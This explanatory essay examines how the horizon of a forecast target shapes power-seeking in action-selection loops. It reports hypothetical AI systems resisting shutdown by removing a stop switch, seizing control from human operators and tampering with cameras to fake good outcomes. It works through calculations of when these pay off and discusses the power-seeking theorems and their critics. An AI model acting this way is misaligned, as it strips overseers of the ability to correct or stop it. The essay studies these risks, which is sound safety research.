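# How the time horizon of a forecast target affects power-seeking when actions are chosen to maximize the forecast

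## Forecasts, targets and horizons

A conditional forecast is a prediction of some quantity if someone takes a particular action, such as next week's sales if a shop cuts its prices, or a patient's blood pressure in a month if the doctor doubles the dose. Anyone who has such a forecast for every available action can simply choose the action with the best forecast. AI safety researchers, who study how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it, have been interested in this method for years because it allows a system that only predicts to be used for making decisions.

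The main worry about choosing actions to maximize a forecast is that this could lead to power-seeking. If owning more machines, or disabling the people who could shut them down, would raise the forecast, the rule picks those actions whether or not the designer had them in mind. The strength of this effect depends a good deal on what is being forecast, especially how far ahead the target is. For example, buying up the neighbouring shops may greatly raise a forecast of wealth in ten years but would do little for a forecast of this week's sales.

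### The selection loop

Let Y be the forecast target, the quantity whose predicted value the rule maximizes, and let a be an action. E[Y | a] is the expected value of Y given a: the average of the values Y could take, each weighted by its probability if someone takes action a. The rule is then:

Take the action a that maximizes E[Y | a].

In the selection loop, a program lists the candidate actions, uses the predictor to compute E[Y | a] for each, carries out the action with the highest value, and repeats these steps from the resulting state of the world.

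Suppose a bakery sets the price of a loaf with a loop that picks the price with the highest forecast for a target, Y. When Y is this week's takings, the predictor forecasts 900 at the low price, 1,050 at the middle price and 980 at the high price, so the loop sets the middle price. If the owner changes Y to the number of regular customers a year from now, the same predictor, with the same knowledge of the town, may well forecast the most regulars at the low price, and the loop would then set that price instead.

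*Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) describes a planner of this kind. It simulates each candidate action for H steps, taking the action at the first step and no action afterwards. It discards any candidate whose predicted course breaks a safety condition, and defers if none is left. It scores the rest by predicted goal value, plus a bonus for reaching the goal, and picks the highest. The planner checks the safety condition against predicted observations, so it can only catch problems that someone specified in advance and that would show up in those observations.

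E[Y | a] should be read as the forecast of Y when someone steps in and does a, which can differ from the forecast when a is merely observed. For example, shops often cut prices when trade is already slack, so past records show price cuts followed by poor sales. A predictor that treats a price cut as evidence of slack trade will then forecast poor sales after any cut, including one that the loop imposes on a healthy shop. *Outcome-Aware Agents* forecasts the effect of an imposed action by predicting the next observation with no action, overwriting the variables that the action sets, and running the simulation on from there. This is exactly right in its test environments, where an action reaches other variables only through the ordinary dynamics.

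### A predictor that wants nothing

The predictor does not need goals for any of this to happen. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made this point about Google Maps in a 2012 critique, preserved as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, but it has no goal of getting the driver to follow that route. Karnofsky called such software a tool, as opposed to an agent, and described each as a two-step program. Both first calculate which action would maximize some parameter. A tool then reports the result to a person, while an agent carries out the action.

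Karnofsky meant this as reassurance, because programmers who can separate the steps can leave out the execution. But the selection loop is the agent version, and programmers can turn the tool version into it with about one line of code. Several people who commented on the critique said much the same.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes predicting from planning more carefully. It describes a myopic predictor, which always gives the best prediction available and never chooses an early output to make later predictions easier. Such a predictor would not convert the world into a supercomputer in order to forecast better, unless it were predicting the behaviour of an agent that would. But the paper also notes that if people always pick the action that the predictor says will lead to the most happy humans, the result may be a world where humans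 merely look happy on camera. The example goes back to *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), in which a planning algorithm searches a predictor's output for futures that look good and finds action sequences that tamper with the cameras. In both examples the predictor is accurate and has no aims. The tampering comes from the search and from a forecast target Y that stands for what the cameras record.

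Bengio and colleagues rely on the same separation in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026): a predictor can learn to forecast the consequences of actions without being trained to bring them about. Training has to preserve this separation because, as *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) points out, a predictor scored on accuracy can influence which action people take by reporting some forecasts dishonestly. The calculations below assume honest forecasts, so any problems come only from Y.

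### Four properties of a target

People tend to describe targets as "short-term" or "long-term", which runs together several things that can vary separately.

The target horizon is the time between the action and the measurement of Y. A loop that uses only the result of the current step has a horizon of one step and is usually called myopic.

A target Y is local if it covers a small part of the world, such as one shop's sales rather than a country's output. A local target can still lie far in the future, and then distant events can affect it. The shop's sales in ten years, for example, depend on where the city builds its roads. A local Y therefore limits what counts as success without limiting which actions might contribute to it. Over a week, most of the outside world has no time to affect the shop, so a short horizon and a local target together leave fewer actions that could contribute.

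Y can also be a total over a period or a level at one date. *Representing Knowledge as Predictions (and State as Knowledge)* (2021) covers both by defining a forecast as the expected sum of the values that a system collects along the way, plus a final value when the course of action ends. Y is a total, such as a year's rainfall, if the final value is zero, and a level, such as the height of the reservoir on 31 December, if the values along the way are zero. A total includes what the system gives up early on, but a level at a later date may not.

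Finally, Y may have a fixed deadline or a rolling window. If a company wants the highest possible profit by 31 December, its horizon shrinks from 365 days on the previous New Year's Eve to one day on 30 December. If it always asks about the next 30 days, its horizon is the same every day, and the end date moves forward for as long as the company exists.

### Power, instrumental incentives and interference

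Power is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals from a given situation. For example, someone with savings can pay for an operation, a holiday or a lawyer, even if they don't yet know which it will be. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) suggests thinking of power as the number of options an agent has, and a measure called POWER formalizes roughly this idea.

An instrumental incentive is a reason to bring about something that raises the target but isn't part of it. A commuter who wants to arrive on time has an instrumental incentive to keep the tank full. Carlsmith gives an example from AI research, in which OpenAI trained two teams of simulated players at hide and seek. The hiders earned reward only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for spotting them, but both teams learned to take control of blocks and ramps because this helped them win.

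Interference is anything others do that would stop, correct or redirect the system. It need not be hostile. An auditor who freezes a budget interferes with a project, and so does a manager who moves its best engineer elsewhere. Since interference usually worsens the project's results, the project leader has some instrumental incentive to prevent both of them from interfering.

Much harmful behaviour does not involve power-seeking. Carlsmith describes an electricity grid whose flawed control system, in certain storms, sends power only to town A and leaves town B in the dark. This harms town B, but the system is not acquiring anything or resisting repair. Similarly, not every side effect, meaning a consequence outside the result the designer asked for, has to do with power. For example, a cleaning robot gains nothing by knocking over a vase.

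An agent can also have an incentive to seek power without acting on it. Carlsmith considers the objection that most people do not seem very power-hungry, and answers that it depends on how easily they can get power. Few people try to found a billion-dollar company, because the effort is enormous and the odds are poor, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. A small calculation shows how the choice depends on the effort, the odds and the time left to enjoy the gains.

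### The stop switch

A system earns 10 per step. Before each step after the first, there is a 1% chance that its operators stop it for good. At the start, the system can remove the stop switch, which ends this risk. Y is the total earned over T steps, minus 5 if the system removed the switch.

With the switch in place, the chance that the system is still running at step t is 0.99^(t−1). Its expected earnings over T steps are therefore 10 + 10 × 0.99 + … + 10 × 0.99^(T−1) = 10 × (1 − 0.99^T)/0.01. Without the switch, it earns 10T − 5.

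| Horizon T | Expected total with the switch | Total without it | Gain from removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 5 | −5.0 |
| 10 | 95.6 | 95 | −0.6 |
| 11 | 104.7 | 105 | +0.3 |
| 100 | 634.0 | 995 | +361.0 |

A selection loop with a horizon of ten steps leaves the switch alone, and one with a horizon of eleven removes it, although the set-up includes no dislike of being stopped. At T = 1 there is no risk to avoid, so removing the switch just loses the 5. Each further step adds earnings that the operators might cut off. The chance of having lost step t is roughly 1% × (t − 1), and each lost step loses 10, so over a short horizon the expected loss from keeping the switch is about 0.05 × T × (T − 1). This loss grows roughly with the square of the horizon, so the net gain from removing the switch rises from 0.3 at eleven steps to 361 at a hundred.

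The crossover at T = 11 depends on the cost of removal and the risk of being stopped. If the cost is 1 instead of 5, removal is worthwhile from T = 6. The crossover falls to T = 2 at a cost of 0.05 and rises to T = 34 at a cost of 50. With the cost at 5, a 10% risk per step lowers the crossover to T = 4, and a 0.1% risk raises it to T = 33.

So no fixed length of time is short in itself. Eleven steps might take eleven seconds or eleven years, and a more capable system can probably remove its switch with less effort, which makes doing so worthwhile at a shorter horizon. Carlsmith makes a similar point about short-term objectives. He thinks they might well help, since they weaken incentives that depend on long-run benefits, but he sees problems with relying on them, including that the timespans short enough to be safe can change with what a system can do in them. In a 2025 essay, he lists an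 adequate time horizon among the conditions for dangerous power-seeking. His example is a coding task due in ten minutes. Breaking into other computers for extra processing power might help in principle, but the system may not have time to break in and then use the extra power. That might change if it could break in within three seconds.

Other properties of the target also affect the result. If Y is the earnings in step T alone, removing the switch gives a higher forecast from T = 2 onward, because the cost of 5 falls in the first step, outside Y. At T = 2, the forecast is 10 without the switch and 9.9 with it. If Y is a total, the result depends on whether the total runs to a fixed deadline or over a rolling window. With a fixed deadline at step 100, removal raises the forecast by 361 at the outset, so the loop removes the switch at once. With a rolling window of ten steps, removal lowers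 the forecast by 0.6 every time the loop runs, even at step 500 if the system has lasted that long. Rolling windows limit power-seeking less when an action changes what is possible in later windows, as when a workshop buys machines.

The example assumes that removal always works. If one attempt in ten fails, and the operators then stop the system before it earns anything, removal raises the forecast only when T is at least 27. If half of attempts fail, T must be at least 162. The risk of failure raises this threshold far more than the fee of 5 does. Carlsmith's essay gives that risk similar weight in its example of an employee who has an even chance of getting away with stealing about $10 million from her company. She has to weigh the money and a life on the run against her present job, her distaste for lying and stealing, and the prospect of getting caught.

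*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) presents a related calculation with no final step. It multiplies rewards by a discount factor γ for every step of delay, so a γ near 1 represents patience and a low γ represents short-sightedness. The system earns r per step and faces a shutdown risk of p per step. It can seize control by giving up the current step's reward and a further one-time amount C. Leaving control with humans is worth r/(1 − γ(1 − p)), and seizing it is worth γr/(1 − γ) − C. With γ = 0.99 and a 1% risk, seizing control is worth more if C is below 48.75 steps' worth of reward. With γ = 0.9 and a 10% risk, that limit falls to about 3.74 steps' worth. With γ = 0.5 and a 50% risk, seizing control is worth less even when C is zero. When C is zero and the risk is 1%, the two options are worth the same at a γ of about 0.91.

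Saklakov concludes that a sufficiently capable and far-sighted system will by default confront the humans in charge, unless strong alignment or institutional measures prevent it. The model does not support a conclusion that strong, because it assumes that every attempt succeeds. The same assumption largely produced the result in the stop-switch example.

Designers can also make the target include a reward for keeping the supervisor. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) does this with a learning system as the child and its supervisor as the mother, whose requests interrupt the child's own work. The child gains by switching her off once the reward for serving a request falls below about 0.82 of the child's reward per step. The protection is therefore fragile, because the reward for serving requests has to rise if the child's own work becomes more valuable.

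*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) shows when a stop can be beneficial, whereas all the models above treat it as pure loss. A robot is unsure whether its planned action would help or harm a human, and a rational human will switch it off only if the action would do harm. If the action is worth +10 with probability 60% and −10 otherwise, acting regardless is worth 2 on average, while letting the human decide is worth 6 because the human blocks the harmful cases. The robot therefore has a reason to keep its off switch. That reason weakens as the robot becomes more confident. At 95%, the two options are worth 9 and 9.5. The reason also depends on Y measuring what the human cares about and on the human stopping the robot for good reasons. In the stop-switch example, the 1% risk of a stop is the same whether the robot's work is useful or harmful.

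The incentive to avoid shutdown can also reverse, so that the agent seeks shutdown instead. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) restates a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about agents that can press their own shutdown button, leave it alone or prevent anyone from pressing it, where the attempt itself has no downside. Under Thornley's assumptions, an agent reliably prevents the button from being pressed if it prefers what it predicts will happen with the button unpressed, and reliably presses it if it has the opposite preference. For example, if Y is the number of faulty parts a factory makes this year, counted as a negative, a loop that maximizes E[Y | a] would shut the line down immediately, because a stopped machine makes no faulty parts.

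## What theorems about optimal behaviour say about discounting

The stop-switch calculation covers one target in one small world. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proves the best-known theorems on the more general question of whether most targets favour gaining power. The theorems keep the discount rate as a variable, so they are also relevant to how the answer changes with the horizon.

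### Markov decision processes and the discount rate

A Markov decision process is a mathematical model of repeated choice. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. These probabilities don't depend on earlier states or actions. A reward function R assigns a number to each state, and a policy is a rule that picks an action in each state.

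The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, is the same as the discount factor in Saklakov's model. A reward k steps away counts γ^k times as much as one now. The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1 − γ), so people often treat this sum as an effective horizon. This horizon is 1 step at γ = 0, 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 steps at γ = 0.99.

This conversion is rough, because discounting has no cutoff. At γ = 0.99, about 37% of the total weight lies beyond step 100. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1,000 that arrives in 50 steps outweighs a reward of 5 now. A forecast target with a horizon of ten steps would not include the later reward at all.

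An optimal policy earns the highest expected discounted total. If a selection loop's target Y is that total, and its predictor is excellent and correctly accounts for the loop's own later choices, then the loop follows an optimal policy and the theorems apply to it.

### The definition of POWER

Turner and colleagues define power as the average of how well an agent could do, starting from a given state, across many possible goals:

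POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the state and R is a reward function drawn at random from a distribution D. V(s, γ) is the highest total discounted reward that any policy can earn from s under R, and E averages over the draws of R. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the current state, because the agent's actions can't change it. Without the factor (1 − γ)/γ, the result would grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

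For example, suppose each state's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In a state the agent can never leave, V is R(s)/(1 − γ), so the expression reduces to the average of R(s), and POWER is 1/2 whatever γ is. If the agent can instead move to either of two states and stay there, POWER is 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

### One diagram at three discount rates

The paper's main example is a diagram in which an agent can shut down, go left or go right. Shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave. Going right leads through an entrance to a room with two states, and the agent can stay in either or move between them. The room on the left also has two states, but the agent can't stay in the upper one and has to move to the lower one before it can return. Neither room has a way back to the start.

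Going right therefore keeps the most options open. The table gives the POWER of the state each action leads to and the share of reward functions for which that action is optimal, with rewards again drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The POWER values follow from the paper's formulas. The paper does not give the shares, which come from integrating over the possible rewards.

| γ | POWER: right | POWER: left | POWER: shutdown | Right optimal | Left optimal | Shutdown optimal |
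|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.500 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.611 | 0.500 | 37.0% | 30.6% | 32.4% |
| near 1 | 0.667 | 0.583 | 0.500 | 47.1% | 29.4% | 23.5% |

At γ = 0 only the next state's reward matters. Each of the three possible next states is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the agent has no tendency to keep its options open. Near γ = 1 the next state's reward hardly matters, and the agent goes wherever it can collect the best reward in the long run. Going right is then optimal for almost half of all reward functions.

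In the middle row, going left leads to more POWER than shutdown, yet shutdown is optimal slightly more often. An agent that shuts down collects the same reward from the first step on, so a high reward drawn for that state counts in full. An agent that goes left must first pass through an entrance, where the reward may be low. In this diagram, an effective horizon of two steps is too short for both rooms to beat shutdown.

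### What the theorems prove

The theorems are about "most" reward functions, where "most" is defined by rearranging a function's rewards among the states in every possible way. One action tends to be optimal over another if, for every reward function, at least as many rearrangements favour the first action as favour the second.

One theorem holds at every γ. It applies when swapping some pairs of states turns every future available after action b into one available after action a, and the agent has no other way to reach the states involved. Then a tends to be optimal over b, because the same swap turns any reward function that favours b into one that favours a. In the diagram, this shows that going right tends to be optimal over going left. It doesn't show that going left tends to be optimal over shutting down. An agent that goes left has to spend a step in the entrance, so swapping states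 can't turn the shutdown future, in which the agent goes straight to one state and stays there, into a future on the left.

Such exact copies are rare, so Turner and colleagues also prove a theorem for γ = 1, where the agent maximizes its average reward per step and only long-run behaviour counts. They describe each long-run pattern by the share of time spent in each state. Let D and D′ now be two sets of these patterns. The theorem requires that:

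- swapping pairs of states turns D′ into part of D;
- no state that appears in D or D′ also appears in any other long-run pattern that could be best for some reward function.

Then, for most reward functions, the best pattern is at least as likely to lie in D as in D′. So agents maximizing average reward tend not to end up in any particular state they could stay in forever. Shutdown is often modelled as such a state, and so is "game over" in Pac-Man, where a player who stays alive can reach thousands of other patterns.

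For γ slightly below 1, the paper proves less. POWER changes continuously with γ, so an action that leads to strictly more POWER at γ = 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1. The paper leaves the matching result, about which actions are optimal, to future work. The claim that optimal policies near γ = 1 tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense is only a conjecture.

An action that leads to more POWER also isn't necessarily optimal for more reward functions. In one of the paper's examples, one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and the other to 2/3, but the first is optimal for only a third of reward functions. The first action can lead to every worthwhile destination that the second can, plus one more. Unless that extra one is the best, the first action only delays reaching the best destination.

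### A longer horizon can reverse the choice

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022), a doctoral thesis, shows that which action leads to more POWER can change with γ. Raising γ therefore does not necessarily strengthen one fixed tendency to seek power.

At γ = 0, if actions have certain outcomes and each state's reward is an independent draw from the same distribution, the actions that gain the most POWER lead to the states with the most immediate successors. At γ = 1, if the agent can stay where it is, no action leads to more expected POWER than staying, because the agent can still reach later anything it could reach by moving now, and rewards aren't discounted for the delay. In one of the thesis's diagrams, the agent can go down, go up or stay. Going down leads to the most POWER when γ is near 0. When γ is near 1, staying leads to the most, and going up leads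 to more than going down.

For example, suppose that one door leads to a room with three exits, each to a state where the agent stays forever, and another leads to a corridor whose only exit opens into a hall with nine such exits. With uniform rewards, the room has a POWER of 0.75 at every γ. The corridor has a POWER of 0.5 × (1 − γ) + 0.9 × γ, which exceeds the room's only when γ is above 0.625. So an agent that seeks POWER with an effective horizon of two steps picks the room, and one with a horizon of ten steps picks the corridor.

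Shortening a system's horizon may therefore redirect its power-seeking as well as weaken it. For instance, a company might invest in research if it looks ten years ahead but hoard cash if it looks only a month ahead. When γ is exactly 0, an optimal agent ignores the number of exits, so it gains POWER only by accident. Turner gives an example with γ = 0.12 where the action leading to less POWER is optimal with a probability of about 0.91.

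### Weighing the future and foreseeing it

A low γ is different from poor foresight, though the two are easy to confuse. An optimal agent at γ = 0 knows the whole diagram but gives no weight to later rewards, while an agent at γ near 1 might give them nearly full weight without knowing how to get them. The theorems cover different values of γ but always assume perfect planning.

Turner and colleagues relax that assumption in an appendix. In their example, an agent makes two moves and has astronomically many actions to choose from. It can reach five final states, but two of them only through one exact action each. With uniform rewards and γ fixed at 1, the agent's POWER at the start grows as it learns, from 1/2 if it acts at random to 3/4 if it can find the three easy states and 5/6 if it can find all five.

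Poor foresight can even be a reason to gather resources. For example, a traveller without a map may do better to carry cash than to buy a ticket for a particular train.

In a selection loop, the designer sets how much the future counts by choosing Y, while foresight depends on the predictor. Suppose Y is wealth in ten years and the predictor can't predict how buying the neighbouring shops would affect it. The forecasts for buying and not buying will then be nearly equal, so maximizing the forecast will barely favour buying. A better predictor could change that even if Y stayed the same.

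### Does counting reward functions matter for a chosen target?

The theorems are hard to apply mainly because they count reward functions, whereas a person picks one target. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) calls this problem designer neutrality, because the theorems assume almost nothing about what designers will choose. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) develops it with an example based on the same diagram. Shutdown has a reward of 3, both states in the left room have 2, both in the right room have 1, and everything else has 0. An agent with these rewards shuts down. If shutdown's 3 is swapped with a 1 in the right room, the agent goes right, at least when γ is above 1/3. But the original agent maximizes its own rewards, so we learn little about its behaviour from what it would do with rearranged ones.

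I think this objection largely succeeds against any attempt to read the shares in the table as probabilities for a real selection loop.

A bakery owner who chooses this week's takings as Y has chosen a single reward function. Most rearrangements of it are targets nobody would ask for, such as one that gives the highest value to a burnt-down shop.

Turner and colleagues partly anticipate the objection. They accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but reply that it may be hard to find one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking. Thorstad answers that this claim needs its own argument. Part of that argument can be given for a selection loop, because the owner had ordinary weeks in mind, but Y also assigns values to states the owner never considered, including ones where somebody has inflated the till's records.

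People's choices of target are also far from random, which can make power-seeking more likely. They tend to ask for profit, output or customers, and more resources usually help with all of these if there is time to use them. A target of profit in ten years probably favours gaining resources more reliably than a random reward function does. A target of this week's takings favours it much less, and a target of few faulty parts favours shutdown at any horizon. When Y is known, it is better to compare the forecasts for each action directly than to count reward functions.

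Thorstad's Dreamland example shows another weakness in counting states. He replaces the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, which the agent can move around in but never leave. If the network has ten states and the agent can stay in any of them, entering it is optimal near γ = 1 for about 76% of uniform reward functions, compared with 23.5% for the single shutdown state. Either designers can remove the danger by offering agents a Dreamland, or sensible agents would value all its states alike, in which case counting states was a poor guide to shutdown as well. The second possibility applies to a selection loop, because if the bakery takes no money in any Dreamland state, having ten of them to choose from scores no higher than having one.

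### How much power, and at what cost to people?

Thorstad also distinguishes between power being useful for many goals, agents pursuing it, and agents pursuing it so far that humanity permanently loses control. He points out that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the law.

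This reply is weaker for a selection loop, which chooses actions only by their forecast of Y. If robbing the bank is among the candidate actions and has the highest forecast, the loop chooses it. Thorstad's suggestion that capable systems will understand morality is weaker here for the same reason. As evidence, he reports that the language model GPT-4o, asked to imagine that its sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up research. A predictor may know equally well that people would object, but that knowledge affects the choice only if their objection lowers Y or if someone has added a separate check on the actions.

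The step to permanent loss of human control is much harder to establish, and Thorstad's criticism applies to selection loops too. A loop that maximizes a bakery's takings gains from a second oven, but this doesn't show that it gains from controlling a country. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow argues in *Instrumental Divergence* that if we assume little about designers, only a few tendencies follow: preserving options, preserving current goals and leaving less to chance. Thorstad reports that Gallow also says disempowering humans could close off options, since it might leave fewer agents to interact with. For example, a loop that maximizes the number of regular customers needs people to be customers. But when Y is known, the loop has no general reason to preserve options, and it keeps one open only if the forecast indicates that it may be useful for Y.

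### Results that don't depend on the draw

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) responds to Gallow and to Thorstad's earlier paper by defining power differently, as the set of lotteries (probability distributions over final outcomes) available to an agent. The agent maximizes expected utility over those outcomes, with no discount rate. This model, with Y as the utility, fits a forecast target measured at one date better than a discounted total does.

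Tarsney proves that if one position offers every lottery that another does and some more, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely than not to choose it, and that the agent chooses it with probability 1 if the larger set of lotteries extends beyond the smaller one in every direction. In that case, the agent could improve on any lottery in the smaller set by shifting a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one.

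That argument works for any utility function that doesn't give every outcome the same value, so it also covers a target chosen by a person. Thorstad's objection to rearranged rewards doesn't apply to it. The argument also implies that the agent would accept some risk to gain power. If the stronger position is worth 0.9, the weaker one 0.8 and failure 0, the agent tries for the stronger position whenever the chance of failure is below about 11%.

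However, the condition is hard to meet. As Tarsney acknowledges, most real choices involve trade-offs, and gaining power usually takes time or money that could have gone directly toward the target. A short horizon makes the condition even harder to meet. For example, a machine that arrives next month adds no new lotteries over this week's takings, and paying for it may remove some.

Relaxing the condition weakens the result quickly. Suppose a position counts as more powerful than another if it contains a relabelled copy of the other's lotteries and at least one more. Tarsney gives a case in which one option assigns three outcomes probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, while the other offers a choice between 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, and 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The second option counts as more powerful because its first lottery is a relabelled copy of the first option's only lottery. Yet an agent that prefers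 the first outcome to the second always takes the first option, and one with the opposite preference always takes the second, so a random agent is equally likely to take either. The additional lottery only benefits agents that would have taken the second option without it.

Tarsney concludes that the idea that agents pursue power by default has some truth but may not predict much, because ranking options by power is often impossible without knowing the agent's goals. He expects it to predict more for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. In a selection loop, the goal is known to be Y, which removes part of that difficulty and leaves the question of whether the power would arrive in time to raise Y.

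## Two game players that act by maximizing a forecast

The theorems above assume an agent that plans perfectly, but a real selection loop relies on a predictor that learned from examples. Two game-playing programs show how such loops behave. One plays the shooting game Doom and forecasts less than four seconds ahead, and the other plays chess and forecasts the result of the whole game. Both choose one action at a time.

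### A Doom player that looks 32 steps ahead

In Doom, the player runs through rooms and corridors, shoots monsters and picks up supplies. Dosovitskiy and Koltun (2016), in *Learning to Act by Predicting the Future*, trained a neural network to play it by forecasting three measurements: health, ammunition and kills. For every available action, the network predicts how much each measurement will have changed after 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 steps. The player then follows this rule:

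Take the action a that maximizes g · F(o, a, g).

Here o is what the player observes now, F(o, a, g) is the list of predicted changes, and g is a list of weights. The dot means multiplying each predicted change by its weight and adding the results. So this is a selection loop in which Y is a weighted sum of future changes in health, ammunition and kills. The network also receives the weights as an input, which makes sense because the measurements 32 steps from now depend on what the player does in the meantime.

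A step lasts 114 milliseconds, so 32 steps take 3.66 seconds. An episode lasts 525 steps, or one minute, unless the player dies first. When choosing an action, the player gives its predictions for 8, 16 and 32 steps ahead weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 1, and ignores those for 1, 2 and 4 steps. Each prediction covers the total change up to that point, so a kill within the first 8 steps counts toward all three weighted predictions and has a total weight of 2. The total weight is 1.5 for a kill in steps 9 to 16, 1 for a kill in steps 17 to 32, and 0 for a later one. The player repeats the calculation at every step, so the 32-step window moves forward as it plays.

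The network learned from the player's own games. The player acted at random at first, then increasingly took the action with the best forecast, while training kept correcting the forecasts against what had actually happened. A forecast for "turn left" is therefore a forecast of what happens if the player turns left and then keeps playing roughly as it has been.

Dosovitskiy and Koltun tested the method in four scenarios:

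- a square room in which the player's health falls steadily and it has to collect health kits;
- a maze with health kits and also vials of poison;
- a simple maze with monsters that shoot fireballs, where health kits and ammunition are scarce;
- a more complicated maze with the same monsters and supplies.

They compared the player with A3C and DQN, two well-known systems of the time that learned from rewards. The table gives average health at the end of an episode for the first two scenarios and average kills for the two battles.

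| Scenario | Doom player | A3C | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square room (health) | 97.7 | 97.5 | 89.1 |
| Maze with poison (health) | 84.1 | 59.3 | 25.4 |
| Battle, simple maze (kills) | 33.5 | 5.6 | 1.2 |
| Battle, complicated maze (kills) | 16.5 | 6.7 | 0.4 |

A version of the player also won one track of a 2016 Doom competition, scoring more than 50% above the runner-up in mazes that the entrants had not seen before. So a forecast window of under four seconds was enough to play well for a minute, at least by 2016 standards.

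To find out which forecasts mattered, Dosovitskiy and Koltun trained reduced versions of the network and tested them in the simple battle maze with varied wall textures. The full version killed 22.6 monsters per episode. A version that predicted all three measurements but only at 32 steps killed 17.2. Versions that predicted only kills killed 10.3 when they predicted at all six distances and 5.0 when they predicted only at 32 steps. Dosovitskiy and Koltun conclude that many forecasts at several distances make a better training signal than a single number. That is plausible, but a network that predicts only kills also can't give any weight to health or ammunition, so the kills-only versions had a different target as well as less to learn from. No version predicted more than 32 steps ahead, so the comparison doesn't show what a longer horizon would do.

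The quality of the predictor also mattered a great deal. With the same target and horizon, a player trained in the simple battle maze killed 33.6 monsters there but only 3.9 in copies of the maze with different wall textures.

### Gathering supplies as a goal and as a means

In the square room and the poison maze, Y is health, so picking up a health kit raises Y directly. In the battles, the standard weights are 0.5 for ammunition, 0.5 for health and 1 for kills. These weights apply to scaled quantities, so 15 units of ammunition or 60 points of health count as much as one kill. Gathering is part of the goal here, so the player's collecting of ammunition provides no evidence about instrumental incentives.

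Changing the weights after training is a better test. Dosovitskiy and Koltun did this with three players. The first had trained with the standard weights throughout, the second with random weights between 0 and 1, and the third with random weights between −1 and 1, so the third sometimes had to avoid kills or waste ammunition. The table compares their results under the standard weights with their results when only kills counted.

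| Weights in training | Weights in the test | Ammunition at end | Health at end | Kills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 83.4 | 97.0 | 33.6 |
| Standard | Kills only | 0.3 | −3.7 | 11.5 |
| Random, 0 to 1 | Standard | 92.3 | 96.9 | 31.5 |
| Random, 0 to 1 | Kills only | 4.3 | 30.0 | 20.6 |
| Random, −1 to 1 | Standard | 49.3 | 94.3 | 28.9 |
| Random, −1 to 1 | Kills only | 21.8 | 70.9 | 24.6 |

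When only kills counted, the player with the most varied training still finished with 21.8 units of ammunition and 70.9 health. Neither was part of Y, so this is some evidence that it looked after both as a means to kills. The evidence is indirect, because the table gives final levels and not the number of items the player picked up, and a player can also stay healthy by dodging fireballs. But health doesn't stay high by itself. When the same player had to get rid of its ammunition and nothing else counted, its average final health was −8.6. (Health can fall below zero when the last hit is a heavy one.)

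The player with fixed training did much worse. It used nearly all its ammunition and usually seems to have died. It had trained with only one set of weights, though, so its forecasts may simply have been poor.

All three players also killed fewer monsters when the target was kills alone than when it also included health and ammunition. The short horizon can explain this. A player that kills 24.6 monsters a minute kills about 1.5 in each window of 32 steps. Once it has enough ammunition for those kills, another box barely raises the forecast, even if the player will run out half a minute later. Giving ammunition its own weight compensates for this, because ammunition serves as a proxy for kills beyond the window. Unfamiliar weights probably account for part of the gap too, since the gap was smallest for the player with the most varied training.

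If someone shortens the horizon to limit power-seeking and the system then performs badly because it neglects its supplies, the obvious repair is to add supplies to the target. The system then gathers them whether or not they are useful. With the standard weights, two of the three players ended the minute with more than 80 units of unused ammunition.

The monsters are the only thing in these mazes that can stop the player, so killing them is a crude way to prevent interference. When only health counted, the two players with random training killed 6.6 and 7.9 monsters on average. Some of these kills may have been accidental, because using ammunition carried no penalty and half of the 256 button combinations include the trigger. Killing was also unnecessary for preserving health. When health and ammunition had positive weights and kills had a negative weight, the player trained on weights from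 −1 to 1 killed nothing and finished with 83.6 health, compared with 69.6 when only health counted.

### A chess network that forecasts the final result

Most strong chess programs search by simulating many possible continuations before each move. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (first released as *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a network that does not search. It forecasts the chance of winning after each legal move, and the program plays the move with the highest forecast. Y is therefore the final result, and the target horizon is the rest of the game, however long that takes.

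The training data came from 10 million games played by people on the website Lichess. For every legal move in every position, Ruoss and colleagues had Stockfish 16, the strongest chess engine at the time, spend 50 milliseconds estimating the chance of winning. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would have taken a single copy of Stockfish more than 24 years. The largest network has 270 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

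The network reached an Elo rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, in fast games against people on Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest several reasons: people tend to resign lost positions while programs play on, the two groups' ratings are hard to compare, and programs are better at punishing an occasional blunder. The network also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, which required finding the whole sequence of moves.

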